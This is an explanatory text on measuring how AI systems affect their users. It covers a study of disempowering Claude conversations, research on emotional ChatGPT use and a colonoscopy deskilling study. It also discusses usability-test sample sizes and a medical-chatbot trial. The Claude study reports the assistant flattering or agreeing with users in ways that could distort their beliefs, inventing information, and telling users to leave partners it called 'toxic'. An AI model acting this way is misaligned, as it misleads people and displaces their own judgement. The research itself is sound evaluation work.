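In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for three ways a conversation with Claude could disempower someone. It could distort the person's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgements with Claude's, or lead them to hand over important personal actions, such as writing a break-up message. They mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did next. They rated the potential for each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, for example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe.

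The sample was about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out 93% of them as irrelevant, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. This potential arose most often when Claude flattered or agreed with the user, and less often when it made things up.

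The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development accounted for about 40% of use, so it lowered the overall rate.

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, including some for related factors such as the user's vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Because only one person labelled the conversations, we can't tell how often two people would have disagreed.

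Fifty conversations are also too few to check such a rare label. Opus rated about 1% of the screened conversations as severe for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of harmless conversations, nearly all of those cases could be false alarms, yet a check of 50 harmless conversations would have a 61% chance of finding no mistake. In a separate test, the small model made the opposite error, screening out about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

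Reading the cluster descriptions exposed another mistake. A scale meant to identify users who treated Claude as an authority over them also picked up users who ordered Claude to call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than a precise measure of the rates.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment were rated thumbs-up more often than average, as were those in which the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted or made judgements against their own values, and these users often expressed regret, such as "it wasn't me". Ratings can reflect harms that users notice, but may miss a false belief that a user has just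 accepted and is grateful for.

This doesn't prove that people prefer disempowering replies. They rated whole conversations, and nobody knows what ratings they would have given if Claude had challenged them. Personal conversations might also get better ratings than failed attempts to fix code, but the pattern was similar across topics, so differences in topic can't fully explain it.

In the same data, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. A change in topics can't explain all of the increase, because it also occurred within the riskiest topics. But the people giving ratings may have changed. For example, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have complained about code, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

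### Emotional use of ChatGPT in records and in a trial

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined usage records with surveys and an experiment. They ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness, requests for emotional support and the chatbot's use of pet names. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months.

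Even among these heavy users, most showed any given sign rarely or never. An average across all users would hide the small number who showed one in more than half of their conversations.

The survey drew 4,076 responses, and the researchers could compare answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to show more signs of emotion in their conversations. This is some evidence that the classifiers measured something real, although people chose whether to answer the survey.

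Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the full results of the experiment in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked). They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished.

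In an early sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. But in the experiment, which assigned voice at random, there was no clear evidence that voice users showed more of these signs. Phang and colleagues conclude that people looking for emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Someone who had only the conversation records could easily have blamed the voice feature for the difference.

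After adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues found that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. But voice users talked for longer, and people who talked for longer tended to do worse, so the adjusted comparison leaves out any harm voice might cause by increasing use. The advantage also disappeared among heavy users.

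Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. The chatbot may have caused this, but participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum. Those who socialised less at the start tended to use it more, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to chat. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the slight overall fall in loneliness.

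### Doctors' performance without AI

A system can also cause harm that doesn't appear in its own records. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* whether doctors who were used to this help did worse without it.

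Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. According to The Decoder, 19 experienced doctors performed these 1,443 procedures. The adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced.

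Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the rate had fallen in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They took this as a sign of "a genuine change in behavior". A comment in the same journal, quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025), goes further and calls the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

The evidence for lost skill is weaker than that. Procedures were not randomly assigned to use AI, so patients examined without it may have differed before and after its introduction in ways other than age and sex. Another change at about the same time, such as a heavier workload, could also have lowered detection. Detection fell in several centres, which makes a local problem less likely but doesn't rule out a change that affected them all. Detection rates from similar centres that had not introduced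 AI would have helped separate these explanations.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have become less attentive when nothing on the screen prompted them, and this could pass after a few weeks without AI. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Romańczyk suggested over-reliance as part of the cause, but over-reliance could mean lost skill or reduced attention. Researchers could test this by withdrawing AI and tracking how quickly detection recovered, or by having the doctors review recorded procedures before and after they started using it. The study also covered only one AI system, and its doctors were very experienced, so it doesn't show what happens to trainees.

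The finding is still a good reason to keep measuring how people perform without AI. The fall could not have appeared in the AI system's own logs, because it occurred in procedures that didn't use the system. A hospital that tracked only AI-assisted procedures might have seen a stable or rising detection rate.

### What the records leave out

Conversation records usually end before the consequences appear. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, but they consider this probably a minimum, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back and say so. They also examined each conversation separately, so they could not connect a request for advice on Monday with the same person's description of the result in a new chat on Friday.

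When people stop using a system, its records no longer show what happens to them. If a patient thanks a clinic's chatbot, follows its advice and ends up in hospital, the conversation log still looks like a success.

Other people never appear in the records, such as the telephone callers who wait longer for a nurse. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. The partners had no chance to give their side, and the records don't show what happened to them.

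Evaluators themselves exclude some people. Phang and colleagues analysed only conversations in English, and Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results. The clinic would make a similar mistake if it tested its classifier only on fluent English, since patients writing in a second language may describe urgent symptoms in words the classifier doesn't recognise.

With the right permissions, the clinic could fill some of these gaps by matching conversations with hospital admissions over the following week. It should include all registered patients, so that the data cover those who gave up on the chatbot or telephoned instead. An admission after self-care advice wouldn't prove that the advice was wrong, because some patients get worse after reasonable advice. The clinic would need to compare chatbot users' admission rates with those of patients with similar symptoms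 whom nurses had assessed, and doctors would need to read the conversations that came before the admissions.

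## Usability tests and how many participants they need

The clinic's records show what patients typed, but not what they looked for on the screen and failed to find. In a usability test, a researcher can watch this happen and set tasks with a known right answer.

### Running a test

In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026) tested a chatbot that helps people choose a laptop. They recruited seven people through Prolific, paid them £10 each, and watched them one at a time in video calls of about 40 minutes. In the first task, participants looked for a laptop that suited their own needs. The other two tasks gave them requirements for a laptop, and the last one changed those requirements halfway through to test whether the chatbot could adapt. Each task ended when the participant found a suitable laptop, stopped looking, or had spent about seven minutes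 on it.

A good task gives people a goal without telling them how to reach it. The clinic could write, "You have had tightness in your chest since this morning, and you take tablets for your heart. Use the website to decide what to do." Writing "Enter your medicines and ask for a nurse" would reveal that the website has a place to enter medicines, and the clinic wants to know whether patients can find it.

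Participants should resemble the people who use the system. Schott and colleagues' participants were aged 24 to 71, but all lived in the UK, spoke fluent English and were registered with a website for online studies. A clinic that recruited this way would miss patients who write in a second language and those who rarely use a computer.

The moderator, who runs the session, tries not to influence it. If a participant asks whether to press a button, the moderator can ask what they expect it to do. In the laptop study, three participants opened the wrong window and needed redirecting. Evaluators should record tasks completed with help separately, because a patient at home has no moderator.

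Thinking aloud captures confusion as it happens. When a reply appeared below the visible part of the screen, one of Schott and colleagues' participants asked, "Where did all that typing go?" A log would have recorded only that the chatbot had replied. Talking also takes time, so evaluators shouldn't treat task times from think-aloud sessions as typical of ordinary use.

Researchers usually record whether each participant succeeded, what errors they made and how long they took. A participant who accepts self-care advice after a pleasant two-minute conversation has still failed the chest-tightness task.

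They then rate how severe each problem is. Schott and colleagues used a scale from 1 (minor) to 4 (critical), based on how many people a problem affected, how much it mattered and whether people could overcome it without help. The study found seven problems. The worst, rated 3, was a feature meant to explain why the chatbot ranked one laptop above another. It showed each laptop's shortcomings as percentage "penalties", which some participants found baffling. A clinic should leave frequency out of its severity ratings, because otherwise dangerous advice to one participant could rank below a confusing button that annoyed five.

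Despite these problems, participants rated the laptop chatbot highly for ease and satisfaction, and six of the seven said they would use or try such a tool. *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026) warns that positive responses may partly reflect an "AI placebo effect", in which people think better of a system because they believe it uses AI. The paper suggests comparing the system with another that also uses AI, and adding evidence from technical or field evaluations.

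### A task with a wrong answer

An AI system can give a wrong answer that looks just like a right one, so evaluators should test whether people notice. For example, the clinic could tell a participant that they take warfarin, a blood thinner, and have a sore back, then ask them to find out which painkiller they can take. The researchers would set up the chatbot to recommend ibuprofen and confidently explain how it reduces inflammation. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, and the warning is in a leaflet on the desk.

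The researcher watches whether the participant opens the leaflet, questions the chatbot or asks for a nurse. Thinking aloud helps distinguish a participant who never doubts the answer from one who finds it odd but accepts it anyway, since the chat log would look the same for both. The moderator should not ask "Are you sure?" after the wrong answer, because that is a hint. Before the participant leaves, the researcher must explain that the advice was wrong.

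The chatbot's answers should be correct in some of the tasks. Otherwise, a participant who distrusts everything the chatbot writes would seem good at spotting errors.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions and rate their confidence in each final answer from 1 to 7. Participants treated contradictions in ChatGPT's explanations as a sign of unreliability, and they looked for sources to check the details. Kim and colleagues asked them not to search the internet themselves, so the study doesn't show how often people would check an answer that way outside the study.

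Researchers can also record checking behaviour automatically. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which researchers planted plausible errors in a model's ranking of survival items and used a browser extension to record when participants copied text, switched tabs or wrote prompts. The extension's record is more complete than a moderator's notes, but a participant who switched tabs could have been checking the answer or reading email. The researchers also told participants to use the model and take the study seriously, or their pay might be reduced, so some may have relied on the model because they thought they had to.

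A volunteer asked to imagine a sore back also has less reason to read a leaflet than someone about to swallow the tablet. But volunteers may be more careful than usual because someone is watching.

### The chance of seeing a problem

Suppose each session has a probability p of revealing a particular problem. The chance that one session misses it is 1 − p. If the sessions are independent, the chance that all n of them miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is:

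1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted a formula of this kind to data from 11 evaluations and found an average p of 0.31. Five participants have an 84% chance of revealing a given problem at that value, but only a 5% chance if p is 0.01.

To find out how many participants would give a 95% chance, evaluators can set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

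n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a p of 0.01, this gives 298.1, so they would need 299 participants.

| Chance that one session reveals the problem | Chance with 5 participants | Chance with 15 participants | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 99.6% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2,995 |

The same equation shows that a test without failures doesn't rule out a low failure rate. If each of n participants has a probability p of failing, the chance that they all complete the task safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p and ln(0.05) is close to −3. This is the *rule of three*. After 300 safe sessions, the true failure rate could still be about 1%.

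With 20 participants, the rule gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%. The approximation is poor for very small groups. With five participants, it gives 60%, while the exact figure is 45%, which still means that the test could miss a problem affecting nearly half of all patients. Both calculations assume that the participants are a random sample of users, which they rarely are.

### The five-user rule

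Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, argued that teams get the best results from testing no more than five people at a time, as often as they can afford. He recommended that a team with the money for 15 participants run three tests of five, fixing the problems found in each test before running the next. He expected the first test to find about 85% of the problems. The second would show whether the fixes had worked and whether they had caused new problems, and it could also uncover deeper problems that earlier participants had not reached because they got stuck on obvious ones.

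This is good advice for improving a design with common problems that are easy to fix, but it is much less useful for showing that a system is safe. If a problem appears in 5% of sessions and the fix did nothing, there is still a 77% chance that the problem won't appear in a second test with five participants.

The 0.31 figure also averages very different values. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, p was only 0.12 for a large office suite, so five participants would find about 47% of its problems. It was 0.58 when people with expertise in both usability and voice systems inspected a telephone banking service. Only five of the 11 evaluations tested users, while in the other six, evaluators inspected the interface themselves.

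Even if p averages 0.31 for a system, its problems may not be equally easy to find. Suppose p is 0.61 for half of them and 0.01 for the other half. Five participants would reveal 99% of the obvious problems and 5% of the rare ones, or 52% overall, rather than 84%. Ten more participants would raise the total only to 57%. The team would keep seeing the same obvious problems and might conclude that little was left to find.

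Results also vary by chance. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, but others found only 55%, so a team that tests five people can't tell whether it has found nearly all the problems or about half. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%.

Center Centre's *Eight is Not Enough* reports that the first five users of an online music shop revealed only 35% of its estimated problems, and that later users ran into new serious problems. It estimates that the site had over 600 problems and that finding them all would take 90 tests. The 35% figure fits the formula if p is about 0.08. Center Centre's explanation for the low figure is that shopping websites can be more complex than the software in earlier studies.

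MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* defends a narrower version of the rule, in which five users should reveal about 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users on the tasks in the test. It points out that nobody can know the total number of problems. It also says the calculation doesn't suit open-ended exploration or tests in which the tasks or type of user change. This is a serious limitation for chatbots, because two patients with the same task card may have very different conversations.

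Nielsen also recommended testing more people when a system has distinct groups of users, with three or four from each of two groups, or three from each of several. But if a problem affects a fifth of patients who write in a second language, a test with three of them has only a 49% chance of revealing it.

The right number also depends on how serious a missed problem would be. Schott and colleagues chose seven participants because Nielsen and Landauer had calculated that seven was optimal for a small project. Nielsen and Landauer assumed that each extra participant cost $1,000 and that finding a problem was worth $1,000. For a very large project, they doubled the assumed costs and valued each problem found at $200,000, which raised the optimum to 20. Even $200,000 may be too low for a fault that could kill a patient. These calculations also used the average p of 0.31, which is far too high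 for a rare harm.

### Why researchers find different problems

As Nielsen and Landauer note, a test finds a problem only if a participant experiences it and the researcher recognises it. If a problem affects 31% of participants but a researcher recognises it only half the time, p falls to 0.155, and the chance of finding the problem with five participants falls from 84% to 57%. If a second, equally observant researcher watches independently, the chance rises to 73%. But if neither researcher knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, they won't recognise wrong advice about combining them, however many participants they test.

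Different evaluators tend to find different problems, which is called the *evaluator effect*. Researchers often measure it by dividing the number of problems that two evaluators both found by the number that at least one of them found. For example, if one evaluator finds 14 problems and another finds 17, and 10 are the same, they have found 21 different problems and their agreement is 10/21, or 48%.

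Hertzum and Jacobsen, in *The evaluator effect* (2003), reviewed 11 studies of think-aloud tests and two kinds of inspection. Average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Both novice and experienced evaluators disagreed, about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. They conclude that a think-aloud study with one evaluator does not give an authoritative account of an interface's problems. This applies to the laptop study, in which Schott did all the coding and severity ratings.

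Rolf Molich, a usability specialist, ran a series of studies in which separate teams evaluated the same product. In the first, four teams evaluated a calendar program. According to Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, they found 162 problems in total, only one of which all four teams found. In a later study, 17 teams evaluated a New York hotel's website, nine with usability tests and eight with expert reviews. They reported 340 different issues. Only nine of these were reported by more than half the teams, while 205 were each reported by only one team, including 61 that the study classed as serious or critical.

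Critics replied that Molich's teams could choose their own methods, tasks and participants, so it was unsurprising that their findings differed. Sauro collected 33 agreement figures from the literature and found a median of 27%. In studies where evaluators watched the same participants, the median was 59%.

That higher figure came from only nine results, some based on two evaluators and five videos. Sauro, Atkins and colleagues added two more results in *Is What You See What You Get?*, which lowered the average for these controlled studies to 48%. They also had four researchers watch the same 16 videos of people booking a flight. Average agreement was 41%, and almost half of the 38 problems came from only one researcher.

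Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had found much the same with four evaluators and four videos. Only 20% of the 93 problems were detected by all four evaluators, and 46% were detected by only one. These differences can't be due to the participants, because every evaluator watched the same ones.

In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) asked 19 experienced professionals to analyse recordings of five users. Nine watched sessions with a moderator and ten watched sessions without one. In both groups, the average professional found about a third of the problems that the group reported. This share depends partly on the size of the group, because each extra professional can add problems that the others didn't report.

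The disagreement over severity is more worrying. Among problems that several people in the moderated group reported, 24% were rated critical by one person and minor by another. In the unmoderated group, the figure was 30%. An organisation that fixes only critical problems could therefore leave a problem unfixed because of who rated it.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a problem. Sauro and colleagues gave their researchers no rules for deciding this, and later removed 23 items that were design suggestions or observations rather than problems. They argue that disagreement can be useful because several evaluators will find more ways to improve the product. That is reasonable for a booking website, but a longer list may also contain more mistakes. The clinic could ask doctors to list in advance what counts as unsafe advice, have two people analyse every recording separately using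 that list, and ask a doctor to settle any disagreement about severity.

### When the answers vary

A chatbot can give different answers to the same input, whereas a booking website usually responds to the same click in the same way. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, reviewed four of their own laboratory studies to see what difficulties this variation causes, and identified five challenges. Two of the studies tested voice assistants in parked cars, with 30 and 21 participants. Another tested a paper mock-up of an image generator with seven designers, and the fourth used a working version.

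| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| People fall back on familiar ways of using a system | Designers typed prompts even when they could sketch |
| Realism makes a study harder to control | Working prototypes gave slow or unexpected responses |
| People can't tell whether the system understood them | Drivers repeated voice commands when a reply was slow |
| Usability questionnaires also measure the model's behaviour | Invented answers and delays affected a car assistant's scores |
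| Interface faults are hard to tell from model faults | An irrelevant image could come from a confusing sketching tool or from the model |

Park and colleagues drew these lessons from four short studies, and expect some to matter less as models improve and people get used to using them. They did not test whether following their recommendations leads to better studies.

Interface faults and model faults need different fixes, but they can be hard to distinguish in a usability test. Suppose a participant types to a clinic's chatbot that she takes heart tablets, and its advice doesn't take them into account. The website may have cut off the end of her message, or the model may have received the whole message and failed to use that information. Both faults look the same on a screen recording, but the clinic can tell them apart if it has logged the exact text the model received.

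Variation also changes the meaning of p. Let q be the chance that the chatbot gives a particular piece of bad advice, and r the chance that a test reveals the problem once a participant has received that advice. Then:

p = q × r

Suppose the chatbot recommends self-care for chest tightness in 10% of runs, and half of participants follow this advice. Then p is 0.05, and a test with five participants has a 23% chance of showing at least one being misled. There is a 59% chance that none of the five receives the bad advice, in which case the test can't show how people would respond to it.

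The value of q also differs between participants. A patient who describes the tightness clearly might get bad advice in 2% of runs, and one who adds "it's probably nothing" might get it in 30%. The outcome of a session therefore depends on who takes part, what they type and which reply the model happens to produce.

Repeated runs help estimate q. Researchers can send a participant's opening message to the chatbot 100 times and count the bad replies. If ten are bad, the true rate for that message is probably between about 5% and 18%. But 100 runs for each of five participants still cover only five people's ways of describing their symptoms. Whole conversations are also hard to repeat, because a different first reply might have led the participant to type something else.

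Fixed outputs help to estimate r. If every participant receives the same bad advice and half of them would follow it, a test with five participants has a 97% chance of seeing at least one person follow it. Kim and colleagues used live ChatGPT in their think-aloud study, but prepared the answers for a later experiment with 308 people to control what each person saw. Fixed outputs can't be used to measure how often the real system makes the mistake. They may also not fit what the participant typed, and they can't answer follow-up questions.

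Event logging shows which participants encountered a rare fault, though it doesn't make the fault more likely to appear. In Park and colleagues' study of the working image generator, logs of which model had made each image helped distinguish slow responses from participants' hesitation. In one of the car studies, logs separated sessions in which the assistant had invented information from those in which it had not, which made the usability scores easier to interpret. Comparing scores between these sessions needs care, because people who ask harder questions may get more invented answers and also be harder to please.

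Logs are especially important when participants can try again. The image study allowed up to three retries before a participant moved on. Suppose a chatbot gives an obviously useless reply in 20% of attempts and participants can make three attempts. If the failures are independent, over 99% of participants will get a usable reply, and a table of completed tasks won't show the useless ones. Retries don't help with plausible mistakes, because someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to retry.

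The clinic could combine these approaches. If repeated runs with real patients' wording produce the bad advice 2% of the time, and 12 of 20 participants follow it when they receive it as a fixed reply, then about 1.2% of such conversations would mislead someone. The estimate is rough because, with only 20 participants, the share who follow the advice could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, and real patients may be more cautious than volunteers. But at that rate, the clinic would need 249 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing even one person misled by the live chatbot.

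## Controlled studies of people using AI on set tasks

Suppose 12 of 20 volunteers make the right decision after using the clinic's chatbot. A usability test can show where the other eight went wrong, but not whether the chatbot helped the 12, who might have done just as well with a search engine. To measure the benefit, researchers need a comparison group that attempts the same tasks without the chatbot. They should also assign people to the groups at random, as METR did with its developers' tasks.

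The comparison group should do what people would do without the AI. If a clinic compared its chatbot with no help, the chatbot might look useful even if it were worse than the leaflets patients already had.

### A trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine they had fallen ill at home and decide what to do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. The five options ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

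The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot that ran on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and participants did not know which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. Participants chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

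They also gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the best action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, while participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. These participants chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone.

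The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were correct, about 47% of the control group's would be. The control group was also more likely to name a condition that the doctors had marked as especially serious. The groups did not clearly differ in how often they chose the best course of action, and all four tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

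People who had used GPT-4o were worse than the control group at identifying what was wrong, but they were more willing to recommend language models for medical purposes. A satisfaction survey would therefore have given a different impression from the task results.

### Where the information was lost

A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when the models had the full scenario. At most 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The rate was therefore about 26 percentage points lower in the conversations than with the full scenario, and at least 34 points lower again in the final answers.

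To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model, but the other nine did not. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

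Some of the first loss may simply reflect differences in what the models were asked. The researchers asked them directly to name conditions, while a participant might ask only whether to see a doctor and get a sensible answer that named no conditions. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

The models also mixed correct suggestions with incorrect ones, naming an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better at picking out correct conditions than if they had chosen at random from the model's suggestions. Two participants seem to have trusted the chatbot for human-like qualities, one because it "seemed pretty confident".

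In the headache scenario, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and got opposite advice. One got a reply that suggested a possible migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room, according to the transcript in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The other was told to seek emergency care, which was correct because the scenario described bleeding around the brain.

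Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages. But only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, an important sign of such bleeding. The model was right to treat that detail as significant, but it should not have reassured the first participant without asking how the headache had started, especially since the other symptoms could also have meant meningitis.

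Some participants corrected the chatbot. In a kidney-stone scenario, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the participant redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients did not predict the result

The researchers tested the models on 236 questions from medical licensing exams about the same conditions. The models usually passed, and in 56 of 60 comparisons they scored higher than participants who used the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the participants using it gave the right answer.

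An exam question gives the relevant facts in medical language and offers a short list of answers. The model doesn't have to identify what the patient has left out or explain its answer so that a worried person acts on it. The exam scores also varied by chance because some conditions had very few questions. Tinnitus had only six, so one more correct answer raised its score by 17 points. This variation would have weakened any measured link between exam scores and participants' results.

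Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with *simulated users*, which are language models instructed to act as people. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge and consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario, for 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the best action in 57.3%, considerably better than the human participants.

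Results from the simulated patients were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find difficult. A ten-point difference between scenarios for simulated patients corresponded to a difference for people of two to three points in choosing the best action, and essentially none in naming conditions. With perfect prediction, both differences would have been ten points. These estimates have wide margins of error because there were only ten scenarios.

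One likely reason is that the simulated patients were too similar. The same model played all of them with the same instructions, while real people differ in vocabulary, patience and what they think is worth mentioning. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one.

Researchers have continued to use simulated patients. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), trainee doctors and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The doctors diagnosed 48% correctly and the models 27%, even though the doctors took 40% fewer turns. This suggests that the models were worse at gathering the information needed for a diagnosis, a skill that exam questions don't test.

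*MedRoundsQA* recommends simulations as a cheaper stage before studies with people. Simulations are useful for finding faults, since a chatbot that fails with a cooperative simulated patient will probably also fail with a confused real one. Passing is much weaker evidence that a chatbot will work with real patients, since Bean and colleagues found a gap between results with simulated patients and results with people.

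Simulations may also start too late. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that test cases are already formulated, so they skip the stage where patients work out how to describe their problem. The clinic's volunteer who typed that his chest tightness was probably nothing had trouble at this stage.

### Does the result still hold?

The participants received £2.25 to act out a written description of symptoms they didn't have, so they had less at stake than real patients. They also couldn't answer questions the scenario didn't cover, but they had a clear account of the symptoms in front of them, which real patients don't have.

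These problems affected all four groups, so they cast more doubt on the percentages than on the comparison between groups. They may still have put the chatbots at a disadvantage, because a good follow-up question doesn't help much if the participant has to guess the answer.

Studying real patients solves this problem, but if they choose which tool to use, the groups may not be comparable. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* examined 116,890 symptom checks completed on the public website Symptomate in 2025. Users chose between a structured questionnaire and a chatbot. If chatbot users were more likely to plan a visit to a doctor, this could be because of the chatbot or because different people had chosen it.

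The scoring in Bean and colleagues' study may also have exaggerated the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, so a model that listed several had more chances to be right than a participant who named one. Naming a condition also matters less to a patient than getting the right care, and the chatbot users did about as well as the control group on that measure.

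The data come from August to October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best. Several tests of newer models have used no human participants. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, for example, found that the advice was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. *MedPI* (2026), which used simulated patients, found that GPT-5 did comparatively well on core medical skills but was well below the standard needed for safe use.

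A low rate of missed emergencies can also be misleading, because a chatbot that sent everybody to hospital would miss none. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies, but chose the right level of urgency in only 42% and 45.5% of all cases because they often overestimated the urgency of milder ones.

Bean and colleagues' percentages don't describe current chatbots. Their finding that a model's score on its own is a poor guide to how well people do when using it is more likely to hold for newer models, because it didn't depend on the models lacking knowledge. On their own, the models they tested could already identify a relevant condition almost every time. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but only another trial with people can show whether that improves their decisions.

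### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it over the next few days using 60 written cases and no human participants (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had played down or exaggerated the symptoms. This gave 16 variants of each case and 960 responses.

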